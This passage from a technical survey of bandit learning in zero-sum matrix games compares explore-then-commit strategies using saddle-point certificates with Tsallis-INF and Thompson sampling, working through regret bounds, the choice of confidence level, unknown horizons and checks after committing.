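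The result applies to very long games. The algorithm restarts after runs of 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 rounds and so on. In the run that covers most of a 100,000-round game, h is about 5,000 for a game with four entries. If the opponent in the example game always plays column 1, the row player has to play (2,1) about 5,000 times before that entry's average counts, and loses at least 1,500 points.

### Settling for the best single row

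The row player can get logarithmic regret more simply by accepting a lower benchmark. In their 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues measure regret against the pure maximin value, the most that a single row can guarantee:

$$v_{\text{pure}} = \max_i \min_j A(i, j).$$

Pure-strategy maximin regret is the learner's shortfall from the pure-strategy maximin value. When the game has a saddle point, this value equals the game's value v, so the shortfall is ordinary Nash regret.

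Their algorithm for a learner who sees the opponent's actions, Maximin-UCB, uses upper limits like those of O'Donoghue and colleagues but always plays one row, the one whose smallest upper limit is highest. When the intervals hold, that smallest upper limit is at least v_pure. If the players then choose a pair whose true payoff is g below v_pure, the pair's radius must still be at least g/2, which can be true only for about 8σ²L/g² plays, with L the logarithm in the radius. Each of these plays loses g. The regret is therefore of order

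$$\sum_{(i,j):\, g(i,j) > 0} \Big( g(i,j) + \frac{\ln T}{g(i,j)} \Big), \qquad g(i,j) = v_{\text{pure}} - A(i,j),$$

whatever the opponent does. In the example game, only (2,1) pays less than 0.5, so the sum has a single term, with a gap of 0.3. The payoffs in column 2 don't matter, and neither does the count of times the opponent plays it.

Ito and colleagues also study a learner who sees only its own payoffs. Tsallis-INF, which earlier sections compared with elimination, has regret of order

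$$\frac{1}{\Delta^c_{\min}} \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\ln T}{\Delta^r_i}$$

if the saddle point is strict, meaning that neither player has another reply that is equally good. Here Δ^r_i is the row player's loss from moving to row i and Δ^c_min is the smallest loss the column player can suffer by moving away from the saddle point. The proof uses the fact that whenever the opponent leaves the equilibrium column, the row player's equilibrium row earns extra, and this offsets the confusion that the opponent creates.

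The constants are large. For the example game at T = 100,000, the proof gives a limit of about 65,000, while playing row 2 against column 1 in every round would lose only 30,000. The algorithm's general bound, 8√(mT) + 2, gives about 3,600.

Neither algorithm always has the better guarantee. Tsallis-INF's is better when the rows are (0, 1) and (−1, −ε) for a tiny ε, because Maximin-UCB may need a very long time to detect that the payoff at (2,2) is below 0, while the gaps that affect Tsallis-INF's guarantee are both 1. When the rows are (0, ε) and (−1, 1), Maximin-UCB has the better guarantee.

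The product of the two gaps in the Tsallis-INF bound is unavoidable for a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions. Suppose the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.01 \\ -0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Row 1 is the equilibrium row, and it beats the other row by 0.01 in column 1. If the opponent plays column 2 in 0.88 per cent of rounds, the two rows differ by only about 0.0013 on average, so the learner needs far more data to tell them apart. A learner who sees the columns can set those rounds aside and compare the rows within column 1.

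Ties make the difference larger. In the matrix with −1 at (2,2) and zeros elsewhere, an opponent who plays column 2 with probability 1/√T forces regret of order √T on any learner who sees only payoffs. If the learner also sees the opponent's actions, Maximin-UCB still has logarithmic regret.

In Akash and Gajane's game, which has a mixed equilibrium, a row player with zero regret by this measure could still score about 16,400 points less over 100,000 rounds than the game's value would give.

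### Why external regret stays at √T

The √T lower bound on external regret from the previous section applies to every two-by-two game with a unique mixed equilibrium, even if the row player knows A exactly. In Akash and Gajane's game, for example, the opponent's equilibrium strategy plays column 1 with probability 0.455, which makes both rows equally good. Suppose the opponent secretly raises or lowers this probability by 0.001 for all 100,000 rounds. Row 1 earns 0.0011 more per round than row 2 if the opponent raises it, and 0.0011 less if the opponent lowers it. A row player who plays row 1 with probability x has external regret of 110(1 − x) if the opponent raises it and 110x if the opponent lowers it. These add up to 110, so at least one is 55 or more.

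The row player can't find out in time which case applies, because the change moves the expected number of column 1 plays by 100, while chance alone moves it by about 157. In a longer game, the opponent uses a smaller shift, proportional to 1/√T, and the regret grows like √T. Nash regret does not have this problem, because the equilibrium strategy earns exactly v in both cases. In the example game, row 1 is the best reply to either column, so a row player who has identified it has no further external regret.

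### Two learners who do not communicate

An opponent can be uncooperative without being hostile. For example, two players may both want to find the equilibrium but have no way to communicate, and each may see only its own actions and payoffs. If each runs a standard bandit algorithm, their average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√t, but the strategies they play in each round may not.

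Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, ask how quickly the played strategies can converge. Written as payoffs to the row player, their lower bound uses the game

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 + \varepsilon & 2/3 - \varepsilon \\ 2/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |\varepsilon| \le 1/12 .$$

In equilibrium, the column player mixes equally whatever ε is, while the row player plays row 1 with probability 0.67 when ε = 1/12 and 0.40 when ε = −1/12. But when the column player mixes equally, both rows have an expected payoff of exactly 1/2, and the row player learns nothing about ε from its payoffs.

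If the column player deviates by δ, ε changes row 1's average payoff by only 2δε, so T rounds give evidence of order Tδ²ε². The row player needs this to be at least about 1. If the players want both errors to be at most f in every round, T f⁴ must be at least about 1, so f can't shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$. If only the expected error matters, the limit improves to $T^{-1/3}$, because the column player can then make rare, large deviations, which are more informative than frequent small ones.

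If the column player in this game commits first, the row player learns nothing more about ε. If the row player's estimate at that point is 0 and the true value is 1/12, it mixes equally and a best-replying opponent gains about 0.04 per round. Players who cannot see each other's actions should therefore agree in advance on the round in which they will commit, instead of each deciding from its own data.

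Fiegel and colleagues match the limit with a version of this agreement. In each round, the players either both explore, by running a standard algorithm for one step, or both play the average strategies learned so far. They choose the same rounds because they share a random number drawn before the game. To bound the expected error, they explore in round $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which means about 3,200 exploration rounds out of 100,000. A designer who knows the horizon can put all of these rounds at the start. The early strategies will then be poor, but the $T^{-1/4}$ limit applies only to players who need good strategies in every round.

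When both players see the actions and the same noisy payoffs, they have identical data. If they agree beforehand on a deterministic test, such as the saddle-point certificate, both will pass it and commit in the same round without further communication.

Players who see each other's actions can also avoid the slower rate. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* that the played strategies can then approach equilibrium at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability, ignoring logarithms, if both players run the same algorithm. The algorithm divides the game into periods that double in length and keeps the strategies fixed within each one. At the start of a period, the players solve the estimated game with an added penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, so every action keeps some probability but poor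 ones get little. Mixing the estimated equilibrium with uniform exploration instead guarantees a rate of only $t^{-1/4}$. In experiments on a set of security games, their algorithm converged faster than simple methods of this kind and than earlier algorithms that do not use the opponent's actions.

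## Commit early or keep sampling

After each exploration sweep, the players can either commit to a pair or play every pair once more. In the example game, one more sweep adds 1.2 to the combined external regret. The sweep's benefit depends on how likely the players are to commit to a wrong pair if they stop now, and on how many rounds they would then play it.

After k plays of each pair, the chance of committing to (1,2) is at most $e^{-0.09k}$, and the same bound holds for (2,1). If we treat these bounds as the actual chances, each sweep cuts the total chance p of a mistake by about 8.6 per cent. Either mistake loses 0.3 per round, so with 100,000 rounds left a sweep saves about 0.086 × p × 0.3 × 100,000 ≈ 2,580p. This is more than the 1.2 lost by playing the sweep until p falls to 0.00046, after about 93 plays of each pair. With 1,000 rounds left, the players should stop once p falls to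 0.046. The acceptable chance of a mistake is inversely proportional to the number of rounds left.

### Choosing δ

A designer who does not know the gaps cannot calculate p, but can limit it through the failure probability δ of the confidence intervals. Write g for the gap that the saddle-point certificate has to resolve, S for the regret of one sweep, and D for the largest loss per round at a wrong pair. With accurate averages the certificate passes after about (8σ²/g²) ln(2mnT/δ) plays of each pair, so the expected regret is at most about

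$$\frac{8\sigma^2 S}{g^2}\ln\frac{2mnT}{\delta} \;+\; \delta D T .$$

Reducing δ raises the first term only logarithmically and shrinks the second in proportion. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{8\sigma^2 S}{g^2 D}\cdot\frac{1}{T}.$$

Only the last factor depends on the horizon. In the example game, S is 1.2, D is 0.6 and g is 0.3, so the best δ is about 44/T and the regret bound is about 595. The designer needs to know the gap to calculate the 44, but setting δ to 1/T raises the bound only to 670.

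| δ | Plays per pair | Regret from exploring | Limit on expected loss from a wrong commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 354 | 425 | 6,000 | 6,425 |
| 0.01 | 405 | 486 | 600 | 1,086 |
| 1/T = 0.00001 | 558 | 670 | 0.6 | 670 |

With a fixed δ, the bound on expected loss grows linearly with the horizon T. At ten million rounds, δ = 0.01 allows an expected loss of 60,000 from wrong commitments, while δ = 1/T keeps the total near 915.

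When the gap is small, even an error probability of 1/T is too strict, because a wrong commitment loses little per round. For two slot machines with a known gap Δ and σ = 1, Garivier and colleagues use 1/(TΔ²), which has the same form as the formula above when S and D both equal Δ.

If an analyst instead uses a simulator to find the equilibrium once, reports it and stops, a wrong report does a fixed amount of harm, however many rounds anyone plays later. If that harm is as bad as wasting W simulator runs, the same calculation for the example game gives δ ≈ 89/W. A δ of 0.01 therefore suits an analyst for whom a wrong report is about as bad as 8,900 wasted runs.

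The wrong-commitment column gives an upper bound, and the actual risk is much lower when the players sample all pairs equally. A wrong pair can pass the certificate only if noise reverses the order of two averages by more than two radii. In the example game with δ = 0.1, the chance that this ever happens is less than one in 500 million, so the players would lose only about 425. Because the bound is this loose, a designer who samples equally can stop exploring sooner by testing paired differences, as described earlier. With δ = 1/T, the test then passes after about 279 plays per pair, and exploration adds 335 instead of 670.

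### What it costs to explore first and exploit later

Better confidence intervals cannot remove all the excess, because some of it comes from separating the two phases. Garivier and colleagues measured this for two slot machines with normally distributed payoffs. They considered only methods that are reliable for every pair of machines under consideration, meaning that regret grows more slowly than any power of T. In a long game the smallest possible regret is then a constant times σ² ln(T)/Δ:

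| Method | Gap known | Gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of plays, then commit | 4 | no number works for all gaps |
| Alternate until the data are clear, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Choose freely in every round | 1/2 | 2 |

Committing doubles the regret whether or not the player knows the gap. For the example game's gap of 0.3, with σ = 1/2 and T = 100,000, the unknown-gap constants give a regret of about 38 for committing and 19 for continuing to sample.

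The factor of two comes from what a player must rule out after sampling both machines n times, namely that the machines are almost equal and their order is reversed. The hardest such alternative to rule out moves both means by Δ/2, so that they meet in the middle. The evidence against it after n plays of each machine is nΔ²/(4σ²). This must reach about ln T for the chance of error to be near 1/T, so n must be about 4σ² ln(T)/Δ².

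A player who never commits ends up playing the better machine almost all the time and so learns its mean very accurately. Only the estimate of the worse machine's mean is still uncertain, and it would have to be off by the whole gap Δ to change the decision. Ruling this out takes only 2σ² ln(T)/Δ² plays of the worse machine.

The same argument works in the example game if the noise is normal. With equal sampling, (1,1) and (2,1) are both near 0.35 in the hardest alternative, with (2,1) slightly ahead, which moves the saddle point to (2,1). Each pair then needs about 128 plays, and exploration adds about 153 to the regret. Players who choose freely in every round need only about 64 plays each of (2,1) and (1,2), which add 38 to the regret.

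Equal sampling therefore incurs four times as much regret here. A factor of two comes from committing, and another factor of two comes from the plays of (2,2), which account for half the regret of each sweep and don't help to locate the equilibrium.

Abe and colleagues prove that no reliable method can beat the free-choice figure in games where every payoff is the sum of one number for its row and one for its column. Their limit is 2σ² ln T times the sum of 1/gap over the equilibrium's row and column. The example game would belong to this class if the payoff at (2,2) were 0.5, and the formula would again give 38.

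Two qualifications favour committing. In Garivier and colleagues' simulations, with a gap of 0.2 and σ = 1, explore-then-commit did very well on short horizons and fell behind only once TΔ² was much larger than 10. The doubling also depends on sampling the two machines equally. With K machines, exploration that samples the best one more often can shrink the penalty, to a factor of at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) if the other machines are equally bad. For ten machines, that is 1.33.

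### Committing provisionally

Plays of the best action add no regret, so the players can improve their estimate of it for free by committing early and checking the alternatives later. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, turned this into a method with four stages:

1. Play both machines equally often for a short time.
2. Play the one with the higher average for a long time.
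3. Play the other one until its average is clearly different from the leader's.
4. Commit to the better of the two.

By the third stage the leader's average is very accurate, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the other machine, as it does for a player who never commits. Jin and colleagues prove that the method achieves the constants 1/2 and 2 in the bottom row of the table.

The idea works well in a matrix game because the certificate allows different counts for different pairs. Suppose the players of the example game explore by playing each pair 51 times, which adds 61 to the regret, and then play the apparent saddle point for 5,000 rounds. The chance that they chose (1,2) or (2,1) is at most about 2 per cent, so they lose at most about 30 on average in those rounds.

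If the players chose (1,1), its radius at δ = 1/T is now about 0.05. The certificate passes once (1,2) and (2,1) have each been played about 201 times, and the 150 extra plays of each add 90 to the regret. The total is about 180, compared with 670 for equal sampling at the same δ. If the certificate does not pass at that point, the players go back to exploring all the pairs.

Zhang and Ying (2023), in *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification*, give a bandit algorithm that achieves the best possible long-run regret. With T rounds in total, it commits permanently to one arm after O(ln T) rounds if the stopping time is fixed in advance, or O((ln T)²) rounds if the stopping time depends on the data.

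### Never committing: Tsallis-INF

The main alternative is for each player to run Tsallis-INF, which needs only the player's own payoffs and never rules out an action completely. Ito and colleagues (2025) analyse the case where both players use it and payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

The row player keeps an estimated total loss for each row. After a round with payoff r, the loss estimate for the row just played is (1 − r)/x − 1, where x was the probability of playing it. The estimate for every other row is −1. Dividing by x makes up for the rounds in which the player did not choose the row, so on average the estimate equals minus the row's true payoff against the opponent's current strategy. If L(i) is the total for row i, the player chooses the probabilities that minimise

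$$\sum_i L(i)\,x(i) \;-\; 4\sqrt{t}\,\sum_i \sqrt{x(i)} .$$

The first sum favours rows with small losses. The second favours spreading the probability, because the square root rises very steeply near zero. The solution is

$$x_t(i) = \frac{4t}{(L(i) - \lambda)^2},$$

where the number λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The column player does the same with the signs reversed.

If a row is worse than the best one by Δ per round, its total loss is larger by about Δt after t rounds, and the probability of playing it falls like 4/(Δ²t). In the example game with the column player on column 1, if we assume for simplicity that the loss estimates are exact, the probability of playing row 2 is about 15 per cent in round 100, 0.4 per cent in round 10,000 and 0.04 per cent in round 100,000. Since probabilities that fall like 1/t add up to a logarithm, the total regret grows like ln T.

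In general, Ito and colleagues prove that each player's external regret is at most of order

$$c_1 \ln T + \sqrt{c_2 T}, \qquad c_1 = \sum_{i \notin I}\frac{1}{\Delta_i} + \sum_{j \notin J}\frac{1}{\Delta'_j}, \qquad c_2 = |I| + |J| - 2 .$$

Here I and J are the supports of the two equilibrium strategies (the largest ones, if there are several equilibria). Δ_i is how much row i loses against the column player's equilibrium strategy, and Δ′_j is the same quantity for column j. A unique pure equilibrium has one action in each support, so c₂ is zero and only the logarithmic term is left. In the example game, c₁ is 1/0.3 + 1/0.3 ≈ 6.7.

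The proof explains why the √T term disappears. Tsallis-INF's regret is at most a constant C times the sum, over all rounds and all rows except one, of √(x_t(i)/t). The analysis can leave out any one row, and at a pure equilibrium it leaves out the equilibrium row. Each remaining term satisfies

$$C\sqrt{\frac{x_t(i)}{t}} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_i\, x_t(i)}{2} + \frac{C^2}{2\Delta_i t} .$$

In a zero-sum game, the two players' combined regret is at least the sum of $\Delta_i x_t(i)$ and $\Delta'_j y_t(j)$ over all actions and rounds, where $y_t(j)$ is the probability of column j. The first terms on the right are therefore at most half the combined regret, and subtracting them from both sides bounds the combined regret by a multiple of c₁ ln T. At a mixed equilibrium, every action in the support has a gap of zero, so the inequality doesn't limit how often those actions are played, and their contribution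 grows like √T.

The proven constants are too large to use for planning. Ito and colleagues obtain C = 19, which gives an upper bound of about 7,300 on the combined regret in the example game, even with its payoffs rescaled to fill the range from −1 to 1.

Regret is also low when the equilibrium is nearly pure. Ito and colleagues tested a two-by-two game in which, at equilibrium, both players use one action almost all the time and the remaining probability shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. A second version of their bound gives regret of order $T^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, and the simulated regret grew at close to that rate.

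### When the equilibrium is mixed

A designer who controls both players can do better than committing when the equilibrium is mixed. Abe and colleagues analyse a form of Thompson sampling in which the players try each pair once, then draw a random matrix in every round and play its equilibrium. Each entry of the matrix comes from a normal distribution centred on that pair's average, with standard deviation σ/√N(i, j).

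For games with a unique equilibrium, Abe and colleagues calculate exactly how fast the sum of both players' gains from switching grows in the long run. When each player mixes two actions with probabilities x₁, x₂ and y₁, y₂, their formula reduces to

$$2\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\frac1{x_1}+\frac1{x_2}\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\frac1{y_1}+\frac1{y_2}\Big)}\right)\sqrt{T}.$$

For Akash and Gajane's game, with σ = 1/2 and T = 100,000, this is about 760. The best explore-then-commit schedule in the earlier table loses about 2,650 on the same measure, and the gap widens with T because that schedule's loss grows like $T^{2/3}$.

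In simulations of six kinds of game with 100,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had a lower final total than both the upper-confidence-bound method and the algorithm of Hait and colleagues. The theory assumes normal noise with known σ, and the method remains unsafe against an opponent who hides a column, as in the earlier example.

### Reasons to commit anyway

In games with a pure equilibrium, committing increases the regret by a constant factor, but the total may still be small. In the example game, a regret of 180 over 100,000 rounds is 0.0018 per round. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis give simplicity as a main reason for studying explore-then-commit. The players need only averages, counts and one table lookup, and the code is easy to check.

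Changing strategy can also be difficult, as in clinical trials that treat patients in groups. A two-machine version of Jin and colleagues' method needs only a constant number of updates, however long the trial, whereas Tsallis-INF and Thompson sampling change their probabilities after every round.

The strongest reason to explore and then commit is the certificate, a few averages and counts from which anyone can verify, at a stated error probability, that a pair is the equilibrium. Tsallis-INF has no such test, though Ito and colleagues prove that in a long enough single run, its most frequently played row and column form the saddle point with probability at least 3/4.

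A designer who values an early decision can include the experiment's length in the objective. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) studies policies that minimise regret plus c times the length of the experiment. Each such policy has the lowest long-run regret of any policy with an equally short experiment. A value of c near zero leads to the lowest regret overall, and a very large c leads to the shortest experiment.

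### When the horizon is unknown

Setting δ = 1/T requires knowing T. When T is unknown, the usual remedy, which Auer and Ortner use, is to guess T and restart with a larger guess whenever the game outlasts the last one. Besson and Kaufmann (2018) show in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* that the regret bound depends on how fast the guesses grow. Doubling the guess preserves a √T bound but multiplies it by about 3.4. Doubling also turns ln T regret into (ln T)², because there are about ln T runs and each has to explore again. Squaring the guess preserves a ln T bound but multiplies it by 4, which is half the factor in Auer and Ortner's own bound.

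Suppose the players of the example game start with a guess of 1,000 rounds and use the certificate, setting δ in each run to one over that run's length. With doubling, they need eight runs to cover 100,000 rounds, and exploration adds about 3,900 to the regret. With squaring, they need two runs, and exploration adds about 1,100.

They can avoid most of this by keeping their old averages, because the intervals hold under any sampling rule. Each time the guess doubles, they recompute the radii with the new horizon and δ, then explore until the certificate passes again. Each doubling adds about 31 plays per pair, which adds about 37 to the regret. Total regret after 100,000 rounds is about 683, plus at most a few points for wrong commitments.

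Besson and Kaufmann also found that continuing without a restart worked better in their simulations, though they could not prove a general guarantee. Tsallis-INF and Thompson sampling do not need to know the horizon in advance.

### When the deadline arrives first

If the gaps are small, exploration may reach its cap before the certificate passes. For T = 100,000, a sensible cap is the 772 plays per pair derived earlier for a one-column game with an unknown gap. In the example game, the certificate at δ = 1/T usually passes before this cap.

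The estimated saddle point can be right even when the certificate fails. If both gaps in the example game were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the certificate would need about 5,000 plays per pair. But at the cap, the chance of committing to (1,2) or (2,1) would be less than 0.1 per cent, and the expected loss would be less than 10 points. If the gaps were 0.02, the players would choose wrongly fairly often, but a wrong choice would lose only about 2,000 points over the rest of the game.

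At the deadline, the players should commit to the estimated saddle point and use the confidence intervals to record the most that either player could still gain by changing actions. If the estimates have no saddle point, the players should play the equilibrium of the estimated matrix or switch to a method that keeps sampling.

Garivier and colleagues build the deadline into the stopping rule for two machines with an unknown gap. After n plays of each, the player commits if the averages differ by more than

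$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(T/2n)}{n}} .$$

The threshold falls to zero as exploration uses up the horizon, because a late mistake affects few rounds. The guarantee for this rule covers only the case of two machines.

### Checking after committing

Committed players see only the payoff of the pair they are playing, so they can detect a change there without extra exploration. To detect a change at (2,1) that gives the row player a reason to switch, they have to play (2,1) again from time to time.

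The right frequency follows from another cost comparison. In the example game, 50 plays each of (1,2) and (2,1) add 30 to the regret. The average of 50 plays has a standard error of at most 0.07, which is small enough to reveal a large change. Suppose the designer expects the payoff at (2,1) to jump to 0.8 once during the game, at an unknown time. The row player then loses 0.3 per round until the next check. If the players check every P rounds, the expected total is

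$$30\cdot\frac{100{,}000}{P} + 0.3\cdot\frac{P}{2},$$

which is smallest at P ≈ 4,500, where it is about 1,340. A designer who expects no change should not check at all after the certificate passes.

Each check should average only new outcomes, because including old ones would hide a change. If a check suggests a change, the players should first play the same pair of actions longer, because reopening exploration after a false alarm adds several hundred points to the regret. If the change is real, they should discard the old data for every pair that may have changed and start again, with the remaining rounds as the new horizon.

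| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| One-off identification in a simulator | Certificate with a fixed δ such as 0.01 |
| Both players under control, pure equilibrium, known horizon | Short exploration, provisional commitment, then the certificate with δ = 1/T |
| Unknown horizon | Double the guess, keep the data and resume exploring until the certificate passes again |
| Deadline without a certificate | Commit to the estimated saddle point and record the largest possible gain from switching |
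| Payoffs may drift | Recheck the neighbouring pairs at intervals, using fresh averages |
| Both players under control, mixed equilibrium | Keep sampling, for example with Thompson sampling |
| Two players who cannot see each other's actions | Tsallis-INF for both |
| Opponent not under control | Do not commit; keep learning from the opponent's choices |
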